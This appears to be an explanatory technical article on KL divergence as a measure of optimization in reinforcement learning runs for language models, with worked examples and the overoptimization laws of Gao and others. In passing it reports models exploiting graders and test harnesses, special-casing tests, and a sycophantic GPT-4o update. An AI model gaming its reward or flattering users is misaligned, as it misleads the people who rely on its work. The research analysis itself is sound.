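# KL divergence as a measure of optimization in long reinforcement learning runs

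## Background: rewards, policies and KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Researchers who train language models with reinforcement learning use it to measure how much the training has changed a model. They care about this because the reward is usually an imperfect proxy for what they want. Some training against such a reward improves a model's outputs, but further training often makes them worse. The best-known laws for this rise and fall describe quality as a function of KL divergence rather than training time or computing power.

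OpenAI researchers fitted those laws in 2022. Since then, runs have become longer, outputs can reach tens of thousands of tokens, and many developers have removed the KL term that kept the model close to its starting point. It is not obvious whether KL still measures the amount of optimization under these conditions, and the answer depends on details of how KL is defined and computed.

### How a reward changes a language model

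A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs to a given prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the *policy*. The *initial policy* is the model's policy at the start of the reinforcement learning run.

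Training repeats a short loop. The software takes a prompt from a dataset, samples one or more outputs from the current policy, gives each output a score (the reward), and adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the core of the update, which for a whole output comes to

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(y | x)

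where x is the prompt, y the output, π the policy and θ its parameters. The gradient on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The factor Ψ is a number for how good y was: if it is positive the update raises the probability of y, and if it is negative the update lowers it. A run can go through thousands or even millions of batches of this.

Ψ is normally an *advantage*, meaning how much better the output scored than the average for that prompt. Two algorithms dominate work on language models, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each token, and uses that prediction as the baseline. PPO also clips its updates, so a token stops contributing gradient once its probability has moved more than a set fraction in the favoured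 direction, relative to the policy that produced the sample. Clipping limits the size of each step, but it doesn't keep the policy close to the initial policy over the whole run.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the advantage for every token in that output.

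### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

The reward can come from a learned model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labelers pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and asked which was better. They then trained a *reward model*, a language model that outputs a single number, so that the gap between two summaries' scores matched the log odds that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring one. A gap of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

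The reward can also come from a *verifier*, an automatic check such as matching answers in mathematics or running a test suite in programming. The training loop is otherwise the same.

Either way, training maximizes a *proxy reward*. The *gold reward* is the score that represents what people really want. The two differ in ordinary ways, such as how they treat length. When labelers edited a summary to improve it and also made it shorter, other humans preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy can exploit a bias like that by writing longer summaries. Verifiers are harder to exploit, though in *Lecture 9* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert notes that models now exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

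*Overoptimization* occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues produced it deliberately by training policies with different strengths of optimization against one reward model and asking labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Stronger optimization made them worse, though the quality predicted by the reward model did not fall, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with labelers' preferences. At the strongest optimization, the summary of a post by a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and summaries of unrelated posts used much the same phrases.

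The failure can also be subtler. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to its GPT-4o model that validated nearly anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, the reward was based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal outweighed the others, while offline benchmarks and A/B tests looked good.

Overoptimization is different from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns a high proxy reward on new prompts too, but the proxy measures the wrong thing.

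Collecting human judgments at every stage of a run would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its score as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then compute both the gold and proxy scores as often as they liked.

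They also compared reinforcement learning with a much simpler method, *best-of-n*, which draws n outputs from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n doesn't change any parameters, but the selected outputs follow a different distribution from the initial policy's, so it also has a KL divergence from that policy and can also overoptimize.

### KL divergence, with a worked example

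Write π for the policy and π₀ for the initial policy. For a given prompt x,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

with the sum running over all possible outputs y. This is the expected log ratio of the two probabilities, over outputs sampled from the policy. For a set of prompts, one averages over the prompts as well. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, which is about 1.44 bits. One way to read the number is as evidence: someone who sees an output from the policy, and has to judge whether it came from π or π₀, gains on average that many nats of evidence in favour of π.

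Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The initial policy gives each of them half the time. After training, the policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. Then

KL = 0.9 · log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

The term for B is negative because B has become less likely, but the total can never be negative. The logarithm is concave, so the average of log(π₀/π) under π is at most the logarithm of the average of π₀/π, which is at most log 1 = 0. Flipping the sign gives KL ≥ 0. Lambert adds that KL is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

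KL is also asymmetric. Swapping the roles of the two policies in the example gives the *forward KL*:

0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.511 nats

Much of the literature calls the direction used above the reverse KL. The two directions differ more if the policy stops giving answer B altogether. KL then rises only to log 2, or 0.693 nats, whereas the forward KL becomes infinite. So a policy can drop half of what the initial policy produced and still have a low KL.

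KL becomes large when a policy favors outputs that were rare under the initial policy. If a policy always gives the same answer, and the initial policy gave that answer with probability p, the KL is log(1/p). That is 6.9 nats for a one-in-a-thousand answer and 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million answer, and there is no upper bound. If the policy produces something the initial policy cannot, KL is infinite. Language models give every token a nonzero probability, which keeps KL finite in ordinary sampling, but a sampler that discards unlikely tokens can make it infinite.

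KL is asymmetric, so it is not a true distance, but much of the literature calls it "KL distance". Gao and colleagues do too, although they write their laws in terms of its square root, d = √KL. Below, *KL distance* always means d, and KL means the divergence itself.

### From single tokens to whole outputs

Nobody can sum over every possible output of a language model. What makes KL workable is that the probability of an output is a product over its tokens, the factorization from which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, start. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

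log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] = Σ log [ π(token t | x, earlier tokens) / π₀(token t | x, earlier tokens) ]

When we average over outputs sampled from the policy, the average of the next term after any fixed beginning is the KL between the two next-token distributions at that point. The KL of a whole output is therefore the expected sum of the KLs at each token, which is called the *chain rule*. The beginnings in this expectation are sampled from the policy, so a difference between π and π₀ after a phrase that the policy never produces adds nothing to the KL.

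If a policy made the shift from 50/50 to 90/10 at each of ten successive tokens, its KL would be 3.68 nats. *Total KL* is this sum over all tokens of an output, and *per-token KL* is the sum divided by the number of tokens. Published figures vary widely on both scales. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue a story in a given style, aiming for a total KL of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Their continuations were 24 tokens long, so these targets equal 0.25 to 0.42 nats per token. The policy behind the gymnastics summary had a total KL of about 250 nats, though its summaries were supposed to stay under 48 tokens. That is more than 5 nats per token, so a typical token was over a hundred times more likely under the policy than under the model it started from.

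### The penalized objective and its optimum

Both of those OpenAI projects built KL into the training itself. Instead of the expected reward alone, they maximized

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the proxy reward, π_ref is the *reference policy*, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the *KL penalty*. The reference policy is often the initial policy, but it can be a later snapshot. In practice, the software subtracts β times the log ratio from the reward of each sampled output.

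Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It rewards variety, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. A reward model that has only scored ordinary text may give useless scores to very different text. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

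The penalized objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Let Z(x) be the sum over all outputs of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), and define

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimize is then KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π_opt. So the best policy is the reference policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

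In the two-answer example, suppose A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and β = 0.455. Then exp(1/β) is 9, so the odds of A go from 1:1 to 9:1 and the optimum is the 90/10 policy. Its penalized score is 0.73. Staying at 50/50 scores 0.50, and always answering A scores 0.68, because the increase in the KL penalty is larger than the extra 0.1 of reward. With β = 10, the optimum would stay close to 50/50, with about 52% for A. With β = 0.1, the odds of A would be about 22,000 to 1. For any β, the optimum gives zero probability to outputs that the reference policy cannot produce.

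The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, and Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret it as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The initial model is the prior, the assumption that the output is optimal is the evidence, and π_opt is the posterior. Training with the penalty then amounts to finding the policy closest to that posterior.

Real runs only approach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated it for a small model with a known reward by sampling many continuations from the initial policy and reweighting them. After 2 million training continuations, their PPO policies earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL, but more training closed most of the gap. They could not estimate the optimum at larger KLs because the reweighting would have needed too many samples.

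### KL as a penalty and KL as a measurement

KL divergence has two uses here. The first is as a penalty term in the objective, where it affects every parameter update and is computed from whatever reference policy the developers choose. The second is as a measure of how far training has moved the policy from the initial policy, which has no effect on the run. The two are often confused, probably because the reference policy in the early projects was the initial policy, so the same number served both purposes.

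The strength of the KL penalty, β, is a poor predictor of the KL at which a run ends. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore used a controller that changed β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the measured KL was above a target and lowering it when the KL was below.

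KL can also be measured without being penalized. Gao and colleagues set β to zero in all their reinforcement learning experiments except those that tested the penalty itself, and still plotted KL on the horizontal axis. In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert shows a more recent GRPO run on the open model OLMo-2-7B, with a verifier as the reward and β at zero. Over about a million sampled outputs, the reward climbs, while the logged KL rises and then fluctuates.

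KL may not be a reliable measure of optimization in long runs. If it were, two runs of the same method at the same KL should be at roughly the same point on the rise and fall of gold reward. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it contains no reward, either proxy or gold, and KL goes up for any change in what the policy writes, whether or not the change is related to the score.

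## How KL became the axis of the overoptimization laws

Stiennon and colleagues were already plotting reward against KL in 2020. The square root in the later laws comes from a pattern that researchers at Anthropic noticed in their training runs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against reward models trained on human comparisons. In each run, reward was roughly linear in the square root of KL for much of training.

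The lines for different model sizes were also roughly parallel when all the policies trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. If that held generally, a developer could use the slope measured on a small model to predict how much reward a large one would gain.

Even in these runs, the straight line held mostly in the earlier part of training. Some of the smaller models became unstable, and Bai and colleagues cut those runs short. They also split their human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and used one as the training reward and the other as a check. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training reward model scored the policy higher than the other did, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit it.

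### Why the square root

Bai and colleagues offer an explanation that works for small changes to the policy. Write the new probability of each output as π(y) = π₀(y) · (1 + δ(y)), so that δ is the relative change. Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so δ averages to zero over outputs from the initial policy. For small δ, the product (1 + δ) · log(1 + δ) is close to δ + δ²/2. Averaging this over outputs from the initial policy gives

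KL ≈ ½ · E₀[ δ(y)² ]

where E₀ is that average. The expected reward changes by E₀[ δ(y) · r(y) ], which is linear in δ. If every δ doubles, the reward gain doubles and KL quadruples, so the gain is proportional to √KL. The linear term would vanish if the initial policy were already at an optimum of the reward, but nobody had optimized it for that reward.

In the example of a prompt with two answers, moving answer A from 50% to 55% gives a KL of 0.0050 nats, and moving it to 60% gives 0.0201 nats, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the KL. The quadratic approximation is less accurate for larger changes. At 90% it gives 0.32 nats when the true figure is 0.368, and at 100% it gives 0.50 when the true figure is 0.693.

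The argument also assumes that training scales up a single pattern of changes. If the pattern shifts during a run, the slope can shift too.

Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of their training stayed in this small-change region. That is hard to believe for whole outputs, because at a KL of 10 nats a typical output is about 22,000 times more likely under the policy than under the initial policy, which puts δ at about 22,000. The change at each token can still be small, since 10 nats spread over 200 tokens averages 0.05 nats per token. But a straight line can also arise without small changes.

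### The largest possible gain at a given KL

Bai and colleagues guessed that the line might be an upper bound on the reward at a given KL. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use a standard inequality from information theory to prove a bound of this form when rewards under the initial policy are Gaussian. The same inequality follows from the penalized objective, because no policy can score higher on that objective than the optimal one.

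The optimal policy's penalized score is β · log Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over outputs from the initial policy. Any policy with a KL of K therefore satisfies

E[r] − βK ≤ β · log Z

Suppose the rewards under the initial policy have mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a Gaussian, log Z equals μ/β + σ²/(2β²), and the inequality becomes

gain = E[r] − μ ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

This is true for every positive β, whether or not anyone used a penalty in training, so we can choose the β that makes the right-hand side smallest. That value is σ/√(2K), and it gives

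gain ≤ σ · √(2K)

A KL of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2 standard deviations, and 8 nats allows at most 4. If σ is the same for every prompt, the same bound holds between the average gain and the average KL, because the square root is concave.

The optimal policy reaches the bound exactly. Multiplying a Gaussian's density by exp(r/β) and rescaling gives another Gaussian with the same width and a mean higher by σ²/β. The KL of this shift is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2K) at every KL. If training stays close to the optimum, the gain will follow a straight line in √KL even when KL is large, so such a line is weak evidence that the policy has changed little.

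Best-of-n also comes close to the bound. Gao and colleagues compute its KL as log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula they take from Stiennon and colleagues. If u is the fraction of the initial policy's outputs with a lower proxy reward than the selected one, then u has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL is the average logarithm of that density. For n = 1,000, the KL is 5.9 nats and the bound is 3.44σ, while the best of 1,000 Gaussian draws is on average 3.24σ above the mean.

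How well this carries over to real rewards depends on the upper tail of their distribution. Aouad and colleagues looked at 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found that the scores deviated from a Gaussian for every prompt, with a longer tail on the low side. Rewards from a verifier that gives only 0 or 1 have no upper tail. If the initial policy passes 10% of the time, a policy that always passes needs a KL of only log 10, or 2.3 nats, and any further KL adds nothing to the reward.

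If the gold reward is Gaussian, the bound also applies to it and limits how quickly quality can improve with KL. But the bound only rises with KL, so Gao and colleagues had to fit curves to data to describe the fall in gold reward.

### Gao's two laws

The data came from an experiment in which Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a gold reward model. The policies were GPT-3 models that OpenAI had first fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and most had 1.2 billion parameters. In each comparison, the output with the higher gold score was labeled as better, so the labels contained no noise. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so the gold rewards below are in standard deviations.

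With d = √KL, they found that gold reward R followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.

Gao and colleagues found both forms by trying different formulas on their data. They chose the best-of-n form after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only afterwards ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results accurately. This is good evidence, but the test covered a fairly short range. KL grows with the logarithm of n, so sixty times as many samples only moved d, the square root of KL, from about 2.4 to 3.2.

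The evidence for the reinforcement learning form is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted it to the low-KL part of each curve and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen the high-KL data when they picked the formula. They also admit that it can't be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. It also violates the Gaussian bound there. With a standard deviation of one, the bound limits R/d to about 1.41, but the formula sets R/d to α − β · log d, which grows without limit as d shrinks.

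"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested two alternatives to the log d term that make the slope at zero finite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) extrapolated much worse. A power law, d · (α − β · d^γ), needed a third coefficient, and its best fits had a small γ, where the curve is almost the same as the logarithmic one. The paper has no theory that predicts the logarithm and uses it because it fits the data.

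### What the coefficients may mean

The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. For best-of-n, both α and β followed roughly logarithmic trends. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew. This smooth change is a large part of the case for KL as the axis, because it allowed Gao and colleagues to predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size.

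"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" connects the two coefficients to different kinds of error in the proxy. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise. When the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, only half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in gold reward. The gold reward still rises with the proxy score, so this kind of error makes the gold curve less steep but never makes it fall.

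The fall needs another cause, which Gao and colleagues think is mostly the policy moving to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. On this reading, noise shows up as the gap between α and the slope of the proxy curve, and the move to unfamiliar outputs shows up in β. They did not test this interpretation separately, and the proxy scores were harder to fit than the gold scores.

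The policy's size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better outputs than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. A measure of optimization would ideally be this consistent across policy sizes, though the comparison covers only two.

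The laws describe averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave differently. One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, which had the highest gold score, 0.55.

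### Finding the peak

The derivative of the curve is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β · log d − β for reinforcement learning. Setting each derivative to zero and solving for d gives the peaks below.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α / (2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α² / (4β²) | exp(2α/β − 2) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
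| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | about 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

Gao and colleagues plot predicted peak scores for best-of-n, but their caption gives the formula for the peak's location, α/2β, instead of its height, α²/4β.

Suppose a reinforcement learning run has α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, values invented for easy arithmetic rather than fitted. The gold reward peaks at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, or a KL of 20.1 nats, where it is 0.2 · 4.48 = 0.90. It is already 0.72 at 4 nats. After the peak, it has fallen only to 0.77 at 50 nats, then drops to 0.39 at 100 nats and returns to zero at 148 nats.

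The curve is quite flat around the peak, so stopping somewhat too early or too late makes little difference. However, the location of the peak is sensitive to the coefficients. Raising β by 10%, to 0.22, moves the peak from 20.1 to 12.7 nats. Using the law to decide when to stop therefore requires good estimates of α and β, which require good measurements of KL.

### The same curve without a reward model

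The rise and fall also appears in methods that have no separate reward model. *Direct alignment algorithms* train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, using a loss that raises the log ratio of policy to reference probability for the preferred output relative to the rejected one. They do not sample new outputs during training. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO).

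In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They repeated each run with seven strengths of the KL constraint. Instead of a gold reward, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one in the dataset.

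This win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. With looser constraints, the policies peaked after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model reached much higher KLs than the larger ones under the same constraints and overoptimized almost at once. IPO was the least affected of the three methods, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline.

Gao's reinforcement learning form fitted these results well, which surprised Rafailov and colleagues. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, which is essentially the best-of-n form, did about as well. The data therefore support using the square root of KL more than they support either formula. They also don't show that KL is the only quantity that would work. Rafailov and colleagues saw much the same rise and fall when they plotted win rates against the square root of an approximate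 forward KL.

### How preference data limits the useful KL

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were barely better than chance. More comparisons gave higher gold rewards, while repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. They found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

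Aouad and colleagues set out to find one. Their simplified model has a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent Gaussian gold reward. For a given prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, picked without knowledge of the rewards, and the policy uses the results to choose a relevant response.

The bound σ√(2K) applies here as before, but the data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the expected reward of those is just the average. The policy therefore cannot do better than to pick the best of about 2pM responses. The best of m Gaussian draws is on average at most σ√(2 · log m) above the mean. Putting the two limits together, and treating the random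 number of relevant responses properly, Aouad and colleagues get

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Once K reaches the logarithm on the right, more KL cannot raise the limit on gold reward. The useful KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data adds at most 0.7 nats. If every response were relevant to every prompt (p = 1), the limit would stop rising at 7.1 nats with 600 comparisons and at 13.3 nats with 300,000. With 500 times as much data, the largest possible gain would increase from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

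They also show that a policy's gain can come within a factor of about √2 of this limit for large M and K, even when the labels are noisy. Their construction compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals the full ranking of those responses.

The theorem explains a plateau in gold reward better than a decline. Its proxy is the average gold reward of each response given the comparisons, so on average it is neither too high nor too low for the responses the policy selects. Optimizing this proxy harder therefore never lowers the expected gold reward, but the same is not guaranteed for a reward model trained by gradient descent.

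For the experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

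However, a straight line in log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxy. The two are hard to tell apart because log M only about doubles over this range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and the square root is almost a straight line over so small a range. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, statistical tests favored the square root. The logarithm is therefore well supported, but taking its square root rests more on the theory.

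A bigger limitation is that Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. Besides best-of-n, they approximated the optimal penalized policy by taking the 8,192 responses from the initial policy and giving more weight to those with higher proxy rewards. Best-of-8,192 has a KL of 8.0 nats, and no weighting of 8,192 samples can exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, relative to equal weights. Reinforcement learning can go far beyond that, and it uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-n. Their fits also concern the height of the peak, while their advice on how much KL to allow comes from the theorem. Because p is a stylized quantity in the theorem, the advice gives a rate of growth but no budget in nats for a particular dataset.

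### Which errors in KL matter

All of these laws assume that someone has measured KL correctly. In long runs this is often doubtful, but not every error does damage.

Suppose the logged KL is always c times the true KL. The logged value of d, which we can call D, is then √c times the true one. Substituting d = D/√c into the two laws gives

best-of-n: R = D · ( α/√c − (β/c) · D )

reinforcement learning: R = D · ( (α + ½β · log c)/√c − (β/√c) · log D )

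Both laws keep their form, and only the coefficients change. The peak moves to c times its true KL, but its height stays the same. For best-of-n, the new coefficients give a height of (α²/c) / (4β/c), which equals the original α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the height is β times the value of d at the peak. The new β is smaller by a factor of √c and the peak's d is larger by the same factor, so the product is unchanged.

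If the log in the illustrative run always showed double the true KL, the peak would appear at 40.2 nats instead of 20.1, still with a gold reward of 0.90. A developer who fitted the law to this log could use the fit to predict the peak and decide when to stop, as long as later runs had the same error. Switching from nats to bits is harmless in the same way, since it multiplies every KL value by c = 1.44.

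The result is different if c changes during the run. Suppose the log is correct when the true KL is 4 nats, but shows only 8 nats when the true KL is 16. The true gold rewards at these points are 0.72 and 0.89. Fitting the reinforcement learning law to the two logged points gives α = 0.454 and β = 0.134, which puts the peak gold reward at 1.47, at a logged KL of 120 nats. But at the second point the run is already close to its true peak of 0.90. If the log continued to show half the true KL, gold reward would start to decline at a logged KL of 10 nats, far below the 120 nats predicted by the fit.

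Stretching the KL axis does not change the highest gold reward in the data, so a developer who measures gold reward directly can still see the peak after it has passed. But it distorts the shape of the curve, and therefore any prediction based on it. If the logged KL falls while the true KL rises, the curve can even double back, with two different gold rewards at the same logged KL.

An error that adds a fixed number of nats also counts as a changing error, because its share of the total shrinks as KL grows. Dividing KL by the number of tokens is harmless only if outputs stay the same length throughout the run.

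## What equal KL does and does not mean

Even a KL value measured without error can be hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues found that equal KL puts two policies at about the same point on the gold reward curve when they come from the same training method with the same settings. This does not hold for policies from different methods. Policies with equal KL can also differ in something more basic, such as whether they learned a task or learned to cheat at it.

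### The KL of best-of-n

Best-of-n is unusual in that its KL has a simple formula, which follows from the density n · uⁿ⁻¹. Here u is again the fraction of the initial policy's outputs with a lower proxy reward than the selected one. For a single random output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n such values is below a given level u only if all n are, which happens with probability uⁿ, and the derivative of uⁿ is the density. Its average logarithm is

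KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]

Under this density, −log u has an exponential distribution with mean 1/n, so E[log u] is −1/n and

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Once n is large, ten times as many samples add only 2.3 nats.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that for language models the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. It would be exact if every value of u belonged to a different output. But a language model's outputs are discrete, so each one covers an interval of u, and the output alone does not determine u. By the *data processing inequality*, applying the same rule to two random quantities never increases the KL between them, so the KL between outputs is at most the KL between the values of u.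 *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) uses this inequality to extend the bound to cases where several outputs share the same reward.

The gap between the formula and the actual KL can be large. Suppose the initial policy gives answers A and B half the time each, and A has the higher reward. Best-of-n returns B only if all n samples are B, so its KL approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, as n grows and never exceeds it. For n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats.

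For long outputs scored by a reward model, the gap is usually negligible. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 1,000 and δ at one in a billion, this bound is 0.002 nats. A 200-token answer whose tokens each had a probability of 80% would have a total probability far below one in a billion.

Short answers are different because a model may repeat the same one many times in 1,000 samples. For these, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on ε, the initial policy's probability of producing the selected output. The estimate is close to the usual formula when nε is small and close to log(1/ε) when nε is large.

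The formula also fails for pass-or-fail verifiers, however long the outputs are. If 10% of outputs pass, best-of-1,000 almost always returns a random passing output, so its KL is log 10, or 2.3 nats. The error grows with n, so it would distort a fitted law, not just rescale it.

### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize. Beirami and colleagues cite later studies in which best-of-n achieved better win rates than penalized reinforcement learning at the same KL.

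The optimum of reinforcement learning's penalized objective has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL, so best-of-n can at most equal it. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the two become nearly the same as outputs get longer, provided n grows exponentially with length. A policy trained perfectly on the penalized objective would therefore use KL about as efficiently as best-of-n. The extra KL that reinforcement learning uses in practice must come from the way real training changes the policy.

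The chain rule helps to locate it. It splits the KL between two policies into two parts:

KL of outputs = KL of proxy rewards + average KL among outputs with equal proxy reward

The first part measures how much the distribution of scores has shifted. The second measures how much the policy's relative probabilities have changed among outputs with the same score. Best-of-n and the penalized optimum both reweight outputs by score alone, so the second part is zero for them.

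A gradient update that makes one successful answer more likely also changes the probability of other text, because all outputs depend on the same parameters. It also reinforces accidental features of the answer, such as a phrase that happened to appear in it. These changes can build up over training because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced, whereas best-of-n always samples from the initial policy.

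Suppose training leads a policy to open every answer with a greeting that the initial policy used 1% of the time, and the reward model ignores greetings. This adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL. Best-of-n reaches the same KL at n = 270, where it improves the proxy reward by almost three standard deviations if rewards are Gaussian.

The second part of the KL can be harmful, though, because outputs with the same proxy reward can have different gold rewards. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy reward than at equal KL. Still, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, and it later peaked at a higher gold reward. This suggests that some of its extra KL affected quality, first lowering it and later raising it.

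### The price of a rare behavior

While irrelevant changes can make KL large, a change that matters a great deal can cost very little. Consider any behavior that an output either shows or doesn't show, such as special-casing the tests in a programming task. Suppose the initial policy shows it with probability p and the trained policy with probability q. The chain rule, this time applied to whether the behavior occurs, gives

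KL = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] + (KL within each of the two groups of outputs)

The last term can't be negative, so the sum of the first two is the least KL that the change requires. A policy achieves this minimum by multiplying the probability of each output that shows the behavior by q/p and the probability of every other output by (1 − q)/(1 − p).

Raising a probability from p = 1/10,000 to q = 1/2 requires a KL of at least 3.9 nats, the sum of the terms 4.26 and −0.35. Raising it to q = 1 requires at least log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. The table gives the minimum KL, in nats, for several starting probabilities.

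| Probability under the initial policy | Raised to 1% | Raised to 10% | Raised to 50% | Raised to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
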